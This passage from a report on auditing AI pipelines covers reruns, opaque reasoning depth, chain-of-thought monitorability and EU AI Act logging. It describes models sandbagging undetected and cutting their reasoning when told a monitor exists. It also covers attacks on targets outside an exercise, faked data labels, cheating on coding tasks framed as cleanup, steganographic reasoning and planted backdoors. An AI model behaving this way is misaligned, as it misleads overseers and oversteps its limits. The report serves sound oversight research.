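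Even if the answer were "12 weeks" in all three rows, that wouldn't prove that the model favours the employer. The model might tend to choose smaller numbers, or it might be answering from memory, which the earlier test with a changed figure could reveal. To tell whether the model favours small numbers or low costs for the employer, the auditor needs a question where the larger number saves the employer money, such as how many months someone must work before qualifying for leave.

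Each test rules out some explanations, but others will always fit every result so far. For example, the generator might always favour the employer, or it might favour the employer unless the employee mentions a lawyer. If none of the test questions mentions a lawyer, the auditor can't tell these two apart.

### Inputs that nobody tested

An audit covers only some possible inputs, so two explanations that agree on every audited case may still lead to different answers later, for example when an employee mentions a lawyer. If they agreed on every possible input, no employee would be better or worse off whichever was true, and an auditor checking rules about conduct wouldn't need to tell them apart. The difference might still matter under a rule about motives.

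A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise evaluations may try to appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently in use. Prompts copied from the log should be harder to recognise as tests because they come from ordinary use.

Testing also has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can alter a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to respond to a secret signal. The alteration can be made so that a tester with realistic computing power, who can only query the original and altered versions, can't find even one input on which they differ. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage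 of classifiers and gives no reason to think that ordinary language models contain such signals, but it means that an auditor can't rule them out in general by querying alone.

A log can still help after someone has used the signal. In the paper's example, a bank's model approves any loan if the applicant alters a few details in a secret way, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The log would contain that application, so an auditor who suspected the trick could rerun it with a slightly different amount and see whether the model still approved the loan.

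### Splitting the generator into smaller stages

A firm can also redesign the generator so that less happens between two logged texts. In the benefits assistant, one stage could extract the figure and the year from each policy, a second could choose the policy that applies, and a third could write the reply. If the choosing stage receives only the policies' titles and years, it can't choose a policy for its cheaper figure. The auditor can rule out that explanation from the log, without reruns.

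Let m be the logged text that reaches the last stage. If that stage receives nothing else that depends on the original prompt,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) × P(y | do(m))

This equation has the same form as the first one, but now the auditor can measure both factors. The auditor can run the earlier stages to see how often they write each m, and give each m to the last stage to see how often it leads to each answer. Each small stage still has a hidden process, but that process covers a smaller decision.

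*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this approach. The test used a model closely related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model broke each question into subquestions, answered each one in a separate context that didn't include the original question, and then answered the original question from the collected answers. The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought, and with a version in which the model wrote all the subquestions and answers in one context.

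| | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after researchers inserted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Score for how much the final answer depended on having the full reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained something misleading, such as a user's wrong suggestion | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

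When subquestions were answered in separate contexts, the final answer depended more on the written steps, and misleading prompts did much less damage. A likely reason is that a wrong suggestion in the original question usually didn't reach the prompts for the subquestions. The subquestion format alone doesn't explain the difference, since misleading prompts did more damage when subquestions were answered in one context than with an ordinary chain of thought.

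Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The model scored 79.7% when it saw a few examples and answered without any written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the benefit of reasoning. Newer models might lose less. A subquestion also may not make sense on its own, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to adjust their examples.

The benefits assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the 2026 policy states that births before July remain under the old rules. A stage that receives only titles and years would choose the 2026 policy for everyone, and some employees would get a wrong answer because of the redesign.

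### How much reasoning fits between two readable texts?

Most current language models are transformers, which calculate each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it back in. So if a problem needs a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to put some intermediate results into text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

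Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two readable points. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, a computer can add eight numbers with seven additions in three steps: it adds four pairs at once, then adds the four results in two pairs, then adds the last two. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

In a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the count goes as follows:

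- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is therefore at most 9. It could be lower, because a different calculation might produce the same results in fewer steps, and finding the shortest one is generally impractical. The Google DeepMind researchers calculated limits for the company's Gemma 3 models ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. For the largest, the formula is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

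These figures assume that the chain of thought is readable, but an auditor without reasoning access can't read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and found that the limit grows in proportion to the number of unreadable reasoning steps. The same arithmetic applies to text that the provider withholds. With 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the largest Gemma 3 model could carry out up to about 11.7 million sequential operations between the prompt and the answer. A firm that wants small stages to limit hidden reasoning should therefore switch off the chain of thought in those stages, if the provider allows it.

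Splitting a task into stages does not itself create more room for hidden reasoning, as long as the stages exchange ordinary text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats text as readable if the model learned to produce it from material that people can understand. Its developers must also not have added outputs the model did not learn this way, or retrained it to use its words as a code for something else. By this definition, ten agents that exchange text have no greater opaque serial depth than the deepest of them. If they exchanged internal activations instead, the depths along the chain would add up.

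Among open-source models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Companies don't publish the depth of their closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Those models include GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

A model's measured depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it in up to 48 steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, that depth is multiplied by roughly the number of steps, usually 12 to 16 in practice.

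The measure also doesn't depend on whether the text makes sense. If training gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth stays the same under Sheffield and colleagues' definition. They chose this definition so that developers could calculate the depth before training a model, and they recommend testing separately how well people can monitor the reasoning.

### What models solve without writing

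We can't tell from a limit of several thousand steps which problems a model can solve within it, so researchers have tested this directly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, and multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately. In a second condition, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it gave no information about any of them.

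| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

GPT-5.5's striking scores should be treated with caution. OpenAI's service doesn't let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have distorted the results for both GPT models. The team switched off reasoning through OpenRouter, which can silently handle unsupported settings, so anyone repeating the test should check that OpenAI reports zero reasoning tokens.

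The filler, which had nothing to do with the problem, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 10 to 11 points. The model may have used the extra positions for calculation. But in one test with Qwen, filler helped even when researchers blocked the filler tokens from drawing on the question, so at least some of the benefit must have another explanation. Researchers need white-box access to find out what a model calculates during filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes an attempt to decode these hidden calculations in models with public weights.

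Filler also helped Claude follow an instruction without leaving any trace of the work. Claude had to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It wrote "N/A" for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and filler did not affect its accuracy on the other problems. The rule is easy because a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. On two harder rules, filler made no significant difference for Claude.

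Other evidence suggests that unwritten reasoning remains quite limited. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model that has learned two facts may still fail to combine them without writing out the steps. For example, finding the birthplace of a film's director requires identifying the director and then recalling where that person was born. Models failed when the second step was unlike the examples in their training, even though they had learned both facts.

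Redwood Research has estimated how long a person would need for the maths problems that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the results are approximate. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model can solve much longer maths problems with written reasoning than without. Anthropic expects that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model isn't doing sophisticated sequential reasoning about it beyond what fits into computing one token. It thinks filler tokens mainly allow more parallel work.

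For the benefits assistant, these limits make an elaborate hidden plan unlikely in a small stage that writes no chain of thought, but they don't rule out a simple preference. Choosing the smaller of 12 and 16 is far easier than multiplying four-digit numbers, so a model could favour the cheaper policy without writing about it. Anthropic similarly notes that subtle forms of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it could, may not need much sequential reasoning.

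### When the text between stages omits the cause

Logged text between stages is useful to an auditor only if the later stages depend on it. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the final answers stayed the same after the researchers inserted a mistake, even with separate contexts. Some of these mistakes may not have affected the conclusion, but the model could also have ignored the subanswers, since the last step included the original question again.

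An auditor can test for this by editing the text. In the split version of the benefits assistant, the auditor could change "the 2026 policy applies" to "the 2023 policy applies" before the last stage runs. If the reply remains "16 weeks", that stage is either correcting the choice or not using it. The firm can prevent both by giving the last stage only the chosen policy, but then that stage can't correct a bad choice.

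Intermediate text could also carry a hidden message. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to write such messages by giving it two questions at once and penalising any visible work on the second question in its reasoning about the first. The model never hid work on the second question in that reasoning, but wrote almost meaningless text and still answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly.

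In another experiment, Qwen was rewarded for correct answers supported by reasoning that would mislead a different model. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. It also learned to treat the cue word as a sign to return to its first answer. An auditor who took the last argument at face value would have misunderstood how the model reached its answer.

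A more ordinary problem is that the text can leave out the reason for a decision, as when the choosing stage writes only "the 2023 policy applies". The firm could ask for a reason, but the model might write that the employee joined before 2026 when it had really picked the 2023 policy because it came last in the list. The auditor would discover this only by reversing the list and running the stage again.

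## How much would access to the reasoning add?

Access to the reasoning adds most when an audit depends on what a model knew or was trying to do, and less when the model's actions are enough to answer the question. The chain of thought can leave out a cause, or justify an answer that the model reached for some other reason, so an auditor still has to test any explanation found there. The value of access may also be falling, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that parts of their newest models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

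### The dispute over black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but can't look inside. An auditor who reruns a pipeline built on a hosted model has this kind of access to the generator.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With the weights and activations, auditors can search for harmful inputs more effectively, study how the model works, and retrain it slightly to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. The researchers also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, to help them decide what to look for.

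In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access. They say it also protects trade secrets and personal data and makes audits easier to standardise. They compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, and would decide on further access according to what the hypothesis requires.

The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can still be too little for a particular audit. Whether outputs are enough depends mainly on whether the property being audited shows up in outputs that the auditor can think to elicit. Outputs are enough to check whether a hiring model breaks a rule against selecting men at a higher rate than women, but querying may never find a secret signal that a developer has planted. The chain of thought doesn't fit neatly into either side's categories, because it is readable text like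 an answer, but providers withhold it as they withhold the weights.

### Measuring the gain

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the gain from reading the reasoning. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the generator compared the years of the two leave policies. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, guesses this from whatever it can see. Let α_Prompt be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt, and α_CoT the accuracy of the best possible monitor that also sees the chain of thought. The gain, or uplift, is

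δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

An auditor with a log also has the answer, which may already reveal a good deal. The two invented generators from the previous section, which both answer "12 weeks" in 80% of runs, show how much this matters:

| What the best possible monitor sees | Accuracy, generator 1 | Accuracy, generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 75% | 80% |
| Prompt and answer | 95% | 80% |
| Prompt and a complete, honest chain of thought | 100% | 100% |

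Generator 1 compares the years in only 25% of runs, so a monitor with access only to the prompt should always guess that the generator ignored them, which is correct 75% of the time. Access to the answer raises this to 95%, because "16 weeks" identifies the 20% of runs in which the generator compared the years and chose correctly. Generator 2 compares the years in 80% of runs, including most of those that end in "12 weeks", so the monitor should guess that it compared them whatever the answer, which is correct 80% of the time. Access to the reasoning would therefore add 5 percentage points of accuracy over the log alone for generator 1 and 20 for generator 2.

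These ideal monitors use each generator's true rates. A real auditor without reasoning access wouldn't know which of the two generators was running, so the gain from seeing the reasoning could be larger than in the table. It could also be smaller, because a real chain of thought may be incomplete or misleading.

### Monitors that see actions, reasoning or both

OpenAI has measured the gain on real models with a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper its researchers published in December 2025. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with a label that they have established separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the safety tests on the company's newest model, describes three kinds of test:

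| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with few possible solutions, such as one that requires certain theorems | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Set a task where they can measure some property of the output, such as cheating on a coding exercise | Whether the output has that property |

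The monitor works under three conditions. An action-only monitor sees the inputs, the outputs, and the model's tool calls with their results, which is roughly what an auditor with a good log would see. A CoT-only monitor sees the inputs and the reasoning. A full-context monitor sees everything.

The score, called g-mean², depends on how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it correctly clears. In its basic form,

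g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72. One that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores 0 because it clears none of the honest runs.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. On average, the CoT-only and full-context monitors scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths, while the action-only monitor scored higher. Reading the reasoning therefore adds less for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty.

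Astra's higher action-only score doesn't always mean it was more open. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures as part of a secret side task. Astra scored better because it hid them where they were easier to spot.

#### When a decline is only noise

A falling score can also be a statistical accident. In the intervention tests, the researchers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and estimate the hint's effect as the difference between the two rates. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they used to keep every question with a positive estimate. But if a hint has no effect, about half of the estimates will still be positive by chance. The monitor then has no influence to detect, and its failure to detect any looks like poor monitorability.

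The researchers split the runs, using 18 of each 30 to decide whether the hint has an effect and only the other 12 to calculate the score. They count an effect only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors. Using the same runs for both steps would favour questions on which the hint happened to look powerful. They applied the new method to a model that had seemed to become harder to monitor during training. The later stages of training had too few valid questions for any score, and the apparent decline came from noise.

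An auditor who tests fifty passages and then reports the effect of the three that looked strongest risks the same error. New runs testing those three would give a fairer estimate.

### When are actions enough?

OpenAI expects an action-only monitor to flag many kinds of severe misbehaviour, because the destructive actions are themselves incriminating. In its sabotage tests, monitors given Astra's actions did much better than monitors given only its reasoning. OpenAI had told Astra to keep the sabotage hidden, which made the test hard for the reasoning-only monitors, but the result shows that access to the reasoning can't replace a log of actions.

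Actions are much less informative when the same behaviour could be deliberate or a mistake. A model that does badly on a safety test may be sandbagging or may lack the ability. Auditors would most want to read the reasoning in such cases, but it may not help. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged questions. It caught nearly all of those sandbagged by Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

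An auditor with rerun access can also look for inconsistent results. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary published on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, points out that such inconsistencies may reveal that a model is failing a test it should be able to pass. Underperforming convincingly is harder across many related tasks than on one.

The reasoning can also show what a model took into account before it acted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet that were outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI also read the reasoning in a subset of runs likely to produce such attacks, and in every one of them Astra had considered what the exercise allowed. Someone who saw only the actions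 might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. The Hugging Face investigators relied on the reasoning for the same kind of finding.

Astra also often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. AISI doesn't know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as simulated, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. Finding out requires reruns with a more convincing simulation.

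In Apollo Research's tests, access to the reasoning changed how much weight a good result could bear as evidence. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, a large improvement judging by actions alone. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence of how Astra behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought and couldn't tell whether Sol had suspected evaluation as often, so it compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5, which mentioned evaluation in 27.7% of samples.

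An auditor of the benefits assistant would need the reasoning mainly to find out whether the model had noticed that the policy was outdated and used it anyway.

### Causes that the answer leaves out

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning and answers of 12 models with public weights, whose chain of thought anyone can read. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong option or leaked information pointing to it. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

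| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have found a trace of the hint in about 33% of cases. Reading the reasoning as well would have raised this to 88%. Of the 9,222 cases in which the reasoning contained such a trace, 63% had none in the answer.

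The share of cases with a trace only in the reasoning varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss mentioned the hint, although 93% of its reasoning texts contained words connected with it. The share also depended on the kind of hint. Answers often acknowledged the professor openly, but when models followed a hint based on leaked or unauthorised information, 62.7% of cases had a trace only in the reasoning.

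These percentages are probably less exact than they look. Some of the words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can easily appear in a text of several thousand tokens for reasons unrelated to the hint, and are less likely to appear in a short answer. But the search also misses paraphrases. Young says that he measured whether a text contains certain words, not whether it reflects what produced the answer.

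He also counted a case as influenced whenever the model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. A model can make that mistake without any hint, so some of the 11.8% may be ordinary errors that the hint didn't cause. Running each question without the hint would show how many. In a real case, the reasoning can help an auditor choose which of the many sentences in a prompt to remove first.

### When the reasoning misleads

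An auditor doesn't need a complete record of the model's thinking. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought isn't fully faithful because it omits part of the calculation, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. Guan and colleagues therefore focus on monitorability, which requires the text to contain the relevant information and the monitor to understand it. Complete faithfulness is a stricter standard and may be impossible to measure.

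An omission is less dangerous than a plausible explanation that happens to be wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, the researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. Anyone reading a single run would have concluded that the medical considerations had decided the answer. The influence was visible only in a comparison of many runs with and without the opinion. (Astra's final answers did mention the opinion more often than Sol's, so the answer is sometimes worth reading as closely as the reasoning.)

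Wording can also mislead a monitor. In coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, Sol tended to describe its workaround as a way around the rules. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup, and the monitor was less likely to flag it. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model looks for arguments that support what it is already inclined to do, but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

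Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive. They want developers who report how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor to include at least one test with biased reasoning. These tests matter because an automated monitor is a language model and may be misled by a well-written excuse as easily as a person.

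Suppose the auditor of the benefits assistant reads the chain of thought and finds the remark, "The 2026 policy probably covers only births after July, so the older one applies." That would be a good reason to answer "12 weeks". To test whether it affected the answer, the auditor can add a sentence to the prompt stating that the 2026 policy covers all births and run the generator another 100 times. If the answers change to "16 weeks", the stated reason probably mattered. If most are still "12 weeks", the remark was at best a small part of the explanation.

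### What the companies disclosed in 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, it reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable.

One reason for concern is that Astra has much more control over how it writes its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI tests this by giving a model an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write it all in lower case or to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can follow such instructions might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

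Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested both models on competition maths problems that they had to answer immediately. Sol had a 50% success rate on problems with a time rating of 3.6 minutes, and Astra had the same rate on problems rated at 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included some of the problems. Even so, the result weakens the earlier evidence, from older models, that unwritten reasoning is quite limited.

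Astra sometimes writes less reasoning when told that it is being monitored. When OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server in a test, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. After the researchers mentioned to Astra that such a monitor existed, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every successful attack.

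#### How far could a model hide its plans?

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The researchers gave it secret maths problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, and a full-context monitor detected this every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference, because a model could work out innocent-looking parts of a forbidden plan in its chain of thought and leave the forbidden part unwritten. The maths problems are a poor test of this, since almost any written work on them is recognisable as maths, and the monitor had instructions to look for maths. The objection seems right. OpenAI's result makes a long hidden argument unlikely, but an auditor shouldn't treat harmless reasoning as evidence that the model's purpose is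 harmless.

#### Why did monitorability fall?

OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the increase in control. It has found that this control rises with the ability to work without written reasoning, which would make the decline a side effect of greater capability.

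The LessWrong commentary accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too big for capability alone to explain. It notes that OpenAI's own earlier research found that reinforcement learning reduces control over the chain of thought, whereas Astra's control increased during that training. The decline also seems concentrated in tests where a model would have something to hide. The commentary says that Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal results through the same layers more than once before writing a token. Davies and Bearman mention press reports of such a design but add that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it. Outsiders can't settle the question without architecture and training details that only OpenAI has.

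Ordinary training alone could remove useful information from a model's reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a model trained to reason briefly needs to keep only what helps it solve the task, and a monitor may need something else. It proposes training models explicitly to be monitorable. This has to be done carefully, because a model penalised for incriminating thoughts may learn to stop writing them down and still misbehave.

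#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other companies have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still considers its reasoning legible and informative. For reasoning of the same length, Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview, at least with the most effective prompt. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, although results have improved with more powerful models.

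Nobody can rank the three companies from these reports, because the reports use different tasks, definitions and measures. In July 2025, around forty researchers, some of them from these companies, called the readable chain of thought a fragile opportunity in their position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). According to TNW (2026), they asked developers to build standardised tests and publish the results with their methods and limitations. More than a year later, Davies and Bearman found that all three companies fully disclosed how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring, but gave only partial information on outside access, readability, faithfulness and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss.

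Most auditors would have only summaries of the reasoning, and even those may be missing. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs.

### What weights and training data add

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from the Astra results that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. White-box access is one candidate, and two experiments give rather different impressions of how much it helps.

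In the 2025 Anthropic-led study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal. They taught it about supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the goal, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

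This supports Casper and colleagues' position, but it doesn't show that the weights were essential. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. Some of them looked for meaningful patterns in the model's activations, but they also used clever prompts and searched the data. Because the fourth group had only one team, differences in skill or luck may also have mattered.

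*AuditBench*, from 2026, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated them with various sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that generated many different prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, apparently because it couldn't make good use of the results.

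For RAG pipelines, *LatentAudit*, also from 2026, reads the generator's activations to judge whether the retrieved passages support an answer. It can do this while the model is writing, without a second model as judge. But a match between the activations and passage B wouldn't show that the answer depended on that passage, just as a correct citation wouldn't.

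## What must be logged, and who may see it?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but its logging rules don't mention the chain of thought. The outsiders who have read raw reasoning at the large developers did so under agreements the companies could have refused.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification, or because it is part of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The benefits assistant probably isn't high-risk, since it only answers questions about leave, but a pipeline that the same firm used to rank job applicants almost certainly would be.

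In 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 12 now applies from December 2, 2027 to Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to Annex I systems. Its requirements are the same as those in the European Commission's *Article 12*, an older copy of the law.

The log must cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
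- monitoring after the sale by the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system

Article 12 lists log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. These logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar minimum for a RAG pipeline might include the version of the document index, the query that found each passage, and the name of anyone who checked the answer.

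No such minimum applies to the applicant-ranking pipeline, so its provider must decide whether the relevant events include every passage and the complete prompt. Even if the provider reasonably considers its log sufficient, an auditor might find that the log lacks a field needed to apply the firm's own hiring rules. Article 12 also does not require a hash chain or any other protection against later changes.

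*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, recommends logging each use of the model and its details to help identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. It also recommends tracking experiments and giving each dataset a unique identifier, so that engineers can trace a model back to its training data. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that was still a draft in 2025, may settle more of the details.

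Even a detailed technical log may not be enough when people and an AI system work together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts doctors' visit notes. After several delayed follow-ups to abnormal test results, investigators would need to know how often doctors had accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. In the applicant-ranking pipeline, they would need to know whether the recruiter read the application or simply accepted the ranking.

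### Who keeps the log, and for how long?

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give a competent public authority access to the logs under its control, on a reasoned request |

The provider and the deployer must keep logs for longer than six months if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months could easily be too short. In the bank example from Ojewale and colleagues, the complaint arrives months after the assistant recommended the mortgage, and a bank that kept its logs for only six months might have none left to audit.

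When a pipeline uses a hosted model, the firm that sells the applicant-ranking software has its prompts, search results and answers "under its control", but the model provider keeps the readable chain of thought. A log can therefore satisfy these articles without containing any readable reasoning.

Article 21 gives access to public authorities, not to an auditor hired by a rejected applicant. The applicant has a different right under Article 86.

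### Can a log explain an individual decision?

Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly strong effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

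Suppose the pipeline advises against interviewing an applicant, a recruiter rejects her, and she asks about the decision. A log that ended with the generator's answer would leave out the rejection. If the log also covers what the recruiter did, it can show the system's role. For example, it could show that the recruiter saw the advice before the application and rejected her eleven seconds later.

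The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. The log shows that the prompt contained her exam results, her work history and a two-year gap in employment, but not which of these mattered. An auditor could rerun the generator with and without the gap in the prompt. Suppose it advises against an interview in 85 of 100 runs with the gap and 20 of 100 without it. The earlier formula then gives a probability between 0.76 and 0.94 that the gap was necessary for the logged advice.

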